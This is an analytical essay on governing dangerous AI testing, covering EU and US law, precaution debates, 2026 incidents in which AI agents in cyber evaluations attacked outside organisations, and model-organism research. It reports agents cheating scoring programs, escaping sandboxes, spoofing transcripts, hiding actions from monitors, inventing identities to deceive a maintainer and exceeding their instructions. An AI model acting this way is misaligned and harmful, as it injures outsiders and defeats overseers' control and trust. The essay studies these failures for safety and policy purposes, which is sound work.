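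A university group that trains a small deceptive model and never releases it is almost certainly outside the Act. The answer is less clear for a company that trains a harmful version of its own product to find out whether its safety training would remove the harm. The experiment is real risk research, but the company will use the result to improve the product, so science may not be the "sole purpose". The Code also lists model organisms among the methods for evaluating a model, so a company might build one partly to meet a legal condition for selling something else. That, too, would be difficult to call a purely scientific purpose.

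If Article 2(6) does not apply, the company may still fall outside the Act unless using the harmful model internally counts as putting it into service. Pistillo argues that it can, though he treats the question as unsettled. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives him some support, because the Commission's exception for purely internal use excludes models with systemic risk. A company that studies a harmful model for a week and then deletes it is probably exempt under Article 2(8), but a company that keeps a harmful version of its best model running for months as a research tool is more likely to fall under the Act.

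A model built only for risk research is probably outside these rules, as long as its developer keeps it away from product work. The danger depends on what the model can do and how well its developer contains it, but the exemption is based only on the model's purpose. Under the London framework for ocean fertilisation, officials first check whether a proposal is really science and then assess what it might do to the environment. The EU AI Act includes only the first check. It states that researchers should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law, but it does not require anyone to assess an exempt model just because it is harmful.

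A court could partly fill the gap by borrowing from chemicals law. Under REACH, "controlled conditions" means having measures in place to limit exposure and the risks from it. If judges read the same condition into the AI Act, researchers who failed to contain a dangerous model would lose the exemption. But judges could just as well follow the EU's data protection law, which defines scientific research broadly, includes privately funded technological development and does not mention scale. Until a court rules on this, each company will first decide for itself whether its research is exempt, much as Japan did with its whaling permits.

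### What the American rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, follow that framework, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law does not prescribe any test, but developers must do the testing they have promised, so how demanding this duty is depends on what they promise.

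*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that because companies know most about the technology, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. This approach is milder than the European one and suits a state that does not yet know which tests are worth requiring, but it works less well if companies respond by promising little.

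SB 53 also requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. That could cover a dangerous evaluation, but only if the possible harm is extreme, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no rules for building a sandbox. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This small research exemption is sensible because a duty to report every successful test would discourage testing.

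New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's SB 53, so, like California, New York relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. SB 53 also inspired Illinois's SB 315, according to Ziosi. Laws of this kind leave containment largely to the framework each company writes.

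Federal testing is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. AI Central reports that the order gave three agencies 60 days to design a review of the most capable models. Developers may give federal evaluators up to 30 days of access before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret criteria, so a company may not know that its model does. The order forbids officials from treating the review as a licence, so the government gets information about a model but no one gains the power to act on a bad result.

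Officials have also used other powers to restrict AI models. AI Central reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend worldwide access to two Anthropic models, and the White House limited an OpenAI model to vetted partners for twelve days after its launch. Whether or not those decisions were justified, proportionality is easier to respect when a law provides options between a voluntary test and a worldwide suspension, such as a short delay while the developer fixes a particular fault.

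Of these rules, only the European ones directly require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The European Code also comes closest to regulating containment, though it mentions sandboxes only briefly. CSIS recommends that governments treat containment and network controls as safeguards in their own right, and accepts that evaluators should not reproduce real networks perfectly.

### The evidence dilemma

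Lawmakers disagree about testing partly because they disagree about whether to regulate AI before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that has become hard to control.

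In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the first AI laws should produce evidence, through risk assessments, independent testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can become an excuse for delay, as it did for tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and that much of the evidence about AI comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. Their proposal resembles the duty to seek better evidence in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement.

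Casper and colleagues' argument is strong for disclosure, which costs little and endangers almost nobody. It is somewhat weaker for testing, because a test can cause the harm it is looking for. Governments might also collect evidence instead of acting on it. Article 5.7 at least requires states to review their measures within a reasonable time, whereas a government could collect reports about AI for years without deciding what finding would make it act. Casper and colleagues could fairly reply that better laws can address both problems, with rules on containment and thresholds set in advance, and that a government needs evidence to know where to set the thresholds.

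*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, suggests matching the response to the kind of harm. It prioritises a fast response for common harms that spread quickly, and recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. The second category is close to the threshold in the Rio Declaration, and varying the response in this way fits proportionality better than applying one standard to everything. But many governments could not carry out this approach yet. In a review of 24 countries, the organisation found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions.

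### Does precaution suit AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden draw on the precautionary principle to argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. If they are right, a government cannot use expert disagreement to justify doing nothing.

Many states would dispute that the precautionary principle binds them outside the treaties they have signed, and the WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle the principle's status in the beef hormone case. Even a binding duty would not determine whether a government should require tests, license developers or ban some models. Druzin and colleagues could reply that many legal duties rule out complete inaction while leaving the means open. That seems right, but it makes their argument more useful against a state with no policy than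 for choosing between the EU's rules and California's.

Another critic, the University of Texas educational programme Ethics Unwrapped, concludes that the precautionary principle probably gives little help with AI. Applying Sunstein's objections, it argues that strict rules would deprive people of benefits such as faster vaccine development, and that nobody knows whether this loss would exceed the harm prevented. It concedes that "better safe than sorry" is not bad advice when experts talk about an apocalypse. The objection works against a strong version of the principle that would halt development, but it has much less force against a duty to test, which leaves most of the benefits in place and can reduce the uncertainty behind the objection.

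*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that risk rules based on precaution were developed for older AI systems that did one job, such as scoring loan applications. A regulator could list what might go wrong with such a system and require tests for it. According to the paper, nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of purposes, so governments should regulate particular applications case by case.

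Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, agree with part of this. They write that most standards for managing AI risks predate today's general-purpose models, and that scientists have no stable consensus to replace them. A company is supposed to begin by defining a system's intended use, which is difficult when the use depends on the prompt and on the tools someone connects. But they treat these as problems to solve, not as reasons for companies to stop assessing the model itself.

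There is a good reason to keep requiring developers to test their models, rather than regulating only the applications. Rules for medical or financial software can deal with a model that gives bad advice to patients or borrowers, but the ability to break into computers is part of the model itself, and anyone who gets past the safeguards can use it. A model can also do damage before it has any application, while its developer is still testing it. A government that prefers to regulate each use separately would therefore also need rules for the testing.

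## AI evaluations that harmed outsiders in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had acted against people and companies that had not agreed to take part in any test during cyber evaluations. All three then paused some of their research, and each decided for itself when to resume.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

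The models had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI says they were running with reduced safeguards and that the main model was a research model used only internally. Agents that should have been working in separate sandboxes communicated with one another, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

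Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, Hugging Face found no changes to the public models, data sets and applications it hosts. But it had to expel an intruder from its production systems and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events.

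OpenAI had earlier signs that its sandboxes were not working. According to its technical report, agents found an unexpected way to communicate in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

The outside investigation was useful but small. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the week of the attack, so most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. The company could also redact the findings. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' statement that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they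 examined were spoofed, so an evaluator who relies on transcripts to find out what a model did will sometimes be reading a false record.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations. The cause was an operational error in work with Irregular, a security firm that builds cyber evaluations, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*. Anthropic has since counted a fourth incident, also in a test built by Irregular. In all four, the model's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

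These models attacked real organisations during an exercise meant to involve attacking only simulated ones, and they did not have to break out of anything to do so. Most of the blame therefore belongs to the people who set up the tests.

Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude is a weak check, although people could have read only a small sample of the transcripts.

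### The Institute's 122 runs

AISI is the part of the British government that tests leading AI models, often before release. Between 25 and 28 July it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It deliberately gave the agents access to the live internet, so they didn't have to escape to reach the outside world, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters.

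According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which could have exposed anyone who installed the software. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

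iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise because names and keywords happened to match.

AISI knows of no resulting harm in the real world, but it writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the activity had begun. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

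In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are rough because some agents built on what others had left behind. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. Nine clean runs rule out only rates above about 28% at the 95% confidence level, so the test is poor evidence that those models are safer.

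Mistakes in the test also contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but adds that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed.

### Who paused what

Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI says it then reviewed each type of work separately. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes first.

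In August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked. It could have started this staged testing in May, when agents first found a way to communicate.

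Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted its internal ones. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September, but some high-risk environments remained on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

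Halting external evaluations protects outsiders from the tests, but if development continues, a company may release a model that no independent party has checked. Anthropic reduced this risk by also pausing some training, but only in the riskier environments.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and said publicly what it would change before resuming them:

- Agents would have much tighter limits on what they could reach on the internet.
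- Monitoring would follow each evaluation as it ran and could flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Evaluators would design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and would check that the intended solution worked.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluations that week. The pause had lasted about nine weeks.

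Of these decisions, AISI's pause comes closest to the biologists' halt of 1974. It covered the most dangerous work, and the researchers knew what they had to do to end it, unlike American virologists whose projects are on hold until officials appoint a review body. Its main weakness is that AISI judged whether it had met its own conditions. The National Cyber Security Centre provides a useful second opinion, but it is part of the same government. AISI also plans an independent review by METR, which would have been more valuable before the tests resumed.

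No regulator ordered any of these pauses, and there is no sign that Hugging Face or the open-source maintainers had a say in when the research restarted.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was looking for obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, it began probing its restrictions and sent 18 requests for help to an outside chatbot. An automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

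A few questions to a chatbot did far less damage than the July attack. But OpenAI had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It ended the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses.

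OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the same date for internal use of the models, but no separate date for evaluations.

Pausing evaluation together with training made sense because the same weakness could affect both, and a company that stops training its strongest models has less need to test them in the meantime. If OpenAI had stopped only the evaluations, it would have kept making models more capable while learning less about them.

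To meet its second condition, OpenAI had to do some dangerous research in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The company had kept a few connections to outside services for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and the flaws gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Other agents escaped from the virtual machines that were supposed to isolate them. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws it found.

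These exercises could have caused another incident, but without them OpenAI would have resumed with the flaws in place. OpenAI's pause allowed experiments that could show whether it was still needed, which the 1974 halt did not.

Outsiders still cannot confirm that the repairs worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

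OpenAI has replaced the pause with a ban on live internet access for its most advanced models during training. The models search a stored copy of web pages instead. OpenAI says that "most evaluation" does not need the live internet either. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This condition is vaguer than those for ending the September pause, but the vagueness matters less than it would for a ban on research, because the stored pages let most of the work continue.

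OpenAI could have gone further and physically separated its data centres from the internet. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that staff would then have to work at data centres around the world, and doubts that the extra security would be worth it. Stored web pages are a reasonable compromise if the remaining connections are secure. The red-teaming gave good reason to doubt that they were, though later repairs may have fixed this.

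### Was live internet access proportionate?

AISI's decision to give its agents live internet access is the easiest of these choices to assess, because it was deliberate and AISI has explained it. Under Selgelid's version of proportionality, AISI must show that the access was suitable, necessary and worth the risk.

AISI gives two reasons for the agents' internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and a test without the internet might underestimate what the models can do, because a human attacker would have it. Internet access is suitable for both purposes.

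It is less clear how much this added to the result AISI wanted. The exercise compared two simulated networks, and the real developers were not part of either. An agent's attempts to deceive them did not show how skilled it was at breaking into the range. They may even have spoiled the measurement, since an agent working on a stranger's software project is not working on the assigned task.

AISI could have handled the downloads with less risk by storing the tools locally or letting agents reach only approved sites. It already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except cyber ranges, so it knew how to do this.

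The argument from realism is stronger. Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's misconfigured tests, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations" because real attackers rely on the internet. If a simulation leaves out a route that an attacker would use, a developer may release a model that is more dangerous than it looked. Irregular has an interest in defending its methods, but the point is sound. However, it supports only controlled access, and AISI's agents could open accounts and write to strangers. Evaluators who want to study deception can have colleagues or paid volunteers play the maintainers.

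A simulated network would probably have revealed the dangerous behaviour as well. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model it tested in simulation in September, attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. After the July incident, Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from a point before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

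These later studies had an advantage because the researchers already knew what to look for. A simulation built in June might not have included a software project with a maintainer to deceive. People may also dismiss a model's behavior in a simulation by saying the model knew it wasn't real. The live test did not settle what the model believed either, because AISI still can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

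A safer substitute lowers the risk that a test may carry. In the earlier regulator example, a test that caught 75% of dangerous technologies was worth 6. Suppose that test used live access, and a simulated version would catch 60%, making it worth 4.8. Live access then adds only 1.2. If an accident would mean a loss of 100, the same as approving a dangerous technology, live access is justified only when the chance of an accident is below 1.2%. Without a simulated version, the limit would be 6%.

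AISI did not publish such an estimate, and the harm from a successful attack on a little-used project might have been much less than 100. But agents acted against outsiders in ten runs, and AISI thinks several of those actions came close to succeeding. The chance of serious harm is unlikely to have been as low as 1%.

The people who bore this risk had no say in it. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let AISI test their models, and AISI's staff chose to run the test, but the maintainer had only published some software. People living near Fort Detrick could at least ask a court to stop the polyoma experiment. AISI could not have asked the maintainer's permission in advance because nobody knew whom an agent would contact. That is a good reason to keep agents from contacting strangers at all, rather than to go ahead without consent.

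Live internet access therefore fails the necessity step and probably the balancing step too. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It writes that it had judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its evaluators will now have to justify internet access each time.

That mistake exposes a gap in the idea of staged testing. With a modified crop, the next stage is a bigger or less enclosed field, so everyone can see when it begins. An AI evaluator who repeats last year's test and changes only the model can be running a much more dangerous experiment. Each substantially stronger model should therefore count as a new stage, even if the rest of the test stays the same.

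### Too dangerous, or a warning in time?

One reading of the incidents is that nobody should have run these tests in the form they took. Adler compared the Hugging Face attack to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight onto people who weren't passengers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The comparison is fair in one respect, because aircraft makers must also test things that may fail. People expect them to keep testing, but away from towns.

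Technology writer Ava Callegari makes a similar argument, reported in Diario TI, that realism does not justify experimenting on other people's systems. She would begin with simulated networks and invented targets, then move to real systems whose owners have given permission. Agents would reach other outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a fixed list of destinations and human approval for some actions. AISI and OpenAI have since adopted measures close to these, which suggests that her proposal was practical.

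The other reading is that the tests revealed a danger that would otherwise have appeared later, in ordinary use, when more people had the models. AISI takes this view of its own incident and describes the behaviour as exactly what AISI exists to uncover. There is evidence that such behaviour also occurs outside badly designed cyber tests. METR has documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, deployed inside the company, was told to keep some results private but got onto the internet and published them.

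In the follow-up, AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model went on attacking as often as before. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, or decide without good reason that the target was simulated, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This finding is useful to developers because it shows that giving a model accurate information about its target may not prevent such attacks.

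But the tests gave less warning than this reading implies. AISI tested Mythos 5 before a wider release, but selected organisations already had access to it. The filters were also off during the tests. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged it at once. If Anthropic is right, ordinary use might have done little harm as long as the safeguards held.

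The second reading is plausible for AISI, which caught the problem itself, published a detailed account within about a week and changed its methods. It is much less plausible for OpenAI, because Hugging Face found and stopped the July attack before knowing who was behind it. The test was also a poor measurement, since the agents were cheating within hours.

OpenAI did not need an attack on another company to learn that agents could get around their isolation. It had evidence from its own systems in May and again in early July, when a pause would have protected Hugging Face. Those warnings did not change its decision to keep testing, so by the standard of the regulator example, they had no value to OpenAI at the time.

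## Building harmful AI models on purpose to study them

Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly, for example to lie to users or to hide a skill until someone types a password, so that they can study the behaviour. By contrast, nobody had trained the models that attacked outsiders in 2026 to do so. The name "model organism" comes from the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study human disease.

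Researchers usually give an existing model a harmful trait by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. They often train a second copy on harmless examples for comparison. They can then look for the cause of the trait, check whether other people can detect it, and see whether more training removes it. Because they put the trait there, they know what a good detection method should find, whereas nobody knows whether an ordinary model has a harmful trait.

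### The case for model organisms

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made the case for this research in 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They worried about models that behave well while their developers are training and watching them, then pursue some other goal once people are using them. There was almost no strong evidence about such failures, and a model that was good at deception would also be good at passing tests for it. They therefore proposed building such models deliberately, beginning with ones that needed a lot of help to misbehave.

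The less researchers have to do to make a model harmful, the closer the danger probably is. If they have to train it explicitly to deceive people, they have shown only that deception is possible. Other developers have good reason to worry about their own models if a model begins to deceive people during ordinary training, or despite training meant to prevent it.

Hubinger and colleagues also had a political purpose. They thought AI companies and governments might one day need to accept expensive restraints, such as a pause, and would do so more readily if the evidence was very strong. They hoped for a scientific consensus like the one on the ozone layer, which made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree on.

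They argued that the research would make people safer whatever it found. If harmful traits are easy to produce, people get a warning, and if they are hard to produce, AI is probably safer than people feared. The second claim is weaker, because researchers may fail to produce a trait only because they tried the wrong kind of training. A commenter on the forum post *Three types of model organism* writes that these models can show that a failure exists but can never rule it out.

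An obvious objection is that researchers would be creating models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. Hubinger and colleagues replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm, and that the risk would be small as long as nobody released the harmful versions. They recommended starting early, with the smallest models that could show the trait being studied. This was a good answer at the time, but it becomes less convincing as models improve. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is no longer safe to assume that a leading model with a harmful goal would be too weak to act on it.

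### How narrow training spreads

The best-known result in this field surprised the researchers who found it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

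The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with a request that gave a reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither kind of training had a similar effect. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in much smaller models, whose inner workings are easier to analyze. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, small enough for a good laptop. One copy was trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless recommendations for extreme sports. They then asked each copy 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. Another AI model judged 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers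 to be misaligned, respectively.

Haseeb and Tahir wanted to know whether the same parts of the network were responsible in all three copies. They examined its attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and picked the five in each copy that contributed most to the change. Three of the five were the same every time. They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

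| Training subject | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the five chosen heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These percentages are higher than the earlier ones because they come from a different set of nine questions. Nine questions is a small sample, and all three copies came from the same original model, but the experiment suggests that quite different kinds of bad advice change a model in partly the same place. This could eventually help developers find or repair the damage.

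The effect may be less robust than the early results implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single percentage can combine behaviour that spread from the training with behaviour the model already showed before it, and that nobody has settled why narrow training has such broad effects.

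Model organisms can also be poor stand-ins for ordinary models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules. On average, the models kept only 85.7% of the originals' score for general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the originals'. When Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, one detection tool improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. A researcher who tests a tool on a damaged model may therefore reject one that would work on a healthy model. This also matters for proportionality, because a badly made model organism carries much the same risk as a good one, but people learn less from it.

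### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, which are the numbers that determine how the models behave. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the models, and OpenAI cannot take them back. Testing only the versions that OpenAI planned to release would therefore have missed much of the danger.

Before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. Retraining substantially improved the model's capabilities in biology but barely improved them in cybersecurity. Overall, both retrained versions remained less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous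 capabilities. gpt-oss added a little to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the "High" threshold. The results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI did not release the harmful versions and published only a general description of how it had made them.

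This is a good use of a dangerous test, because OpenAI ran it before an irreversible release that a bad result could have stopped. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better data or tools might have made the model more dangerous, and attackers can keep trying for years with methods that did not exist in 2025. OpenAI also judged the result itself and wanted to release the model, although METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave feedback on the work.

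Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing a new model with those already available. A series of small increases can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more capable than the release before it, no single release looks important, but together they make attackers 63% more capable (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

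### A laboratory trial with harmless tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in which mid-2025 models did not significantly help people complete a series of laboratory tasks. It was the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human help in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

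The tasks were modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

Hong and colleagues kept the trial safe by choosing tasks that required relevant skills but were not dangerous even in combination. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens. The bacteria were harmless K-12, the strain that NIH relied on in the 1970s. The virus does not cause disease and carried only the gene for a fluorescent protein. An ethics board approved the trial, and an advisory board that included biosecurity experts authorised publication of the results after considering the risks.

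The study's design gave up some realism. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to set one up or obtain materials. They did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the DNA work was simpler than usual. These simplifications probably made success easier for both groups. They may also have hidden some of the benefit of AI, which might help most with planning a project and fitting its parts together.

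Researchers who use safe substitutes always face this problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring how similar tasks are and checking whether results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks. It gives explaining a quarter of the variation as an example of an adequate result, which is a modest standard. Nobody can check whether results on the harmless task predict results on the dangerous one without running the experiment that the substitute was meant to avoid.

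The trial is also easy to overinterpret because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so it could have missed a real difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

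A moderate benefit from AI is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for these tasks and models. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might need to detect, and the trial's estimate is well below that. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilful users could do better.

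### Is this gain-of-function research?

AI safety researchers have argued about this comparison on their forums for years. Critics say that the case for model organisms is the same one virologists made for their experiments, that creating the danger in a laboratory helps researchers warn people and prepare defences. They expect AI researchers to underestimate the risks in the same way, partly because people become attached to their own work and because those who worry least are the most likely to do it. They also doubt that artificial examples will persuade anyone, since a sceptic can reply that the model misbehaved because somebody trained it to.

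Defenders answer that a weak model that outwits a weak supervisor cannot hurt anyone. They think most AI researchers would take the incident seriously as a warning if the model had behaved well for a long time beforehand. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* argues that if nobody may build these models, researchers may have no way to test a safety technique before they first need it. Some defenders accept that tuning models for dangerous skills is riskier than the rest of this work and want outsiders to oversee it.

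One reply to that post says the research should be judged by how dangerous the new function is, which seems right. "Gain-of-function" covers harmless virology as well as the ferret studies, and "model organism" covers a similar range, so four comparisons are more useful than the label.

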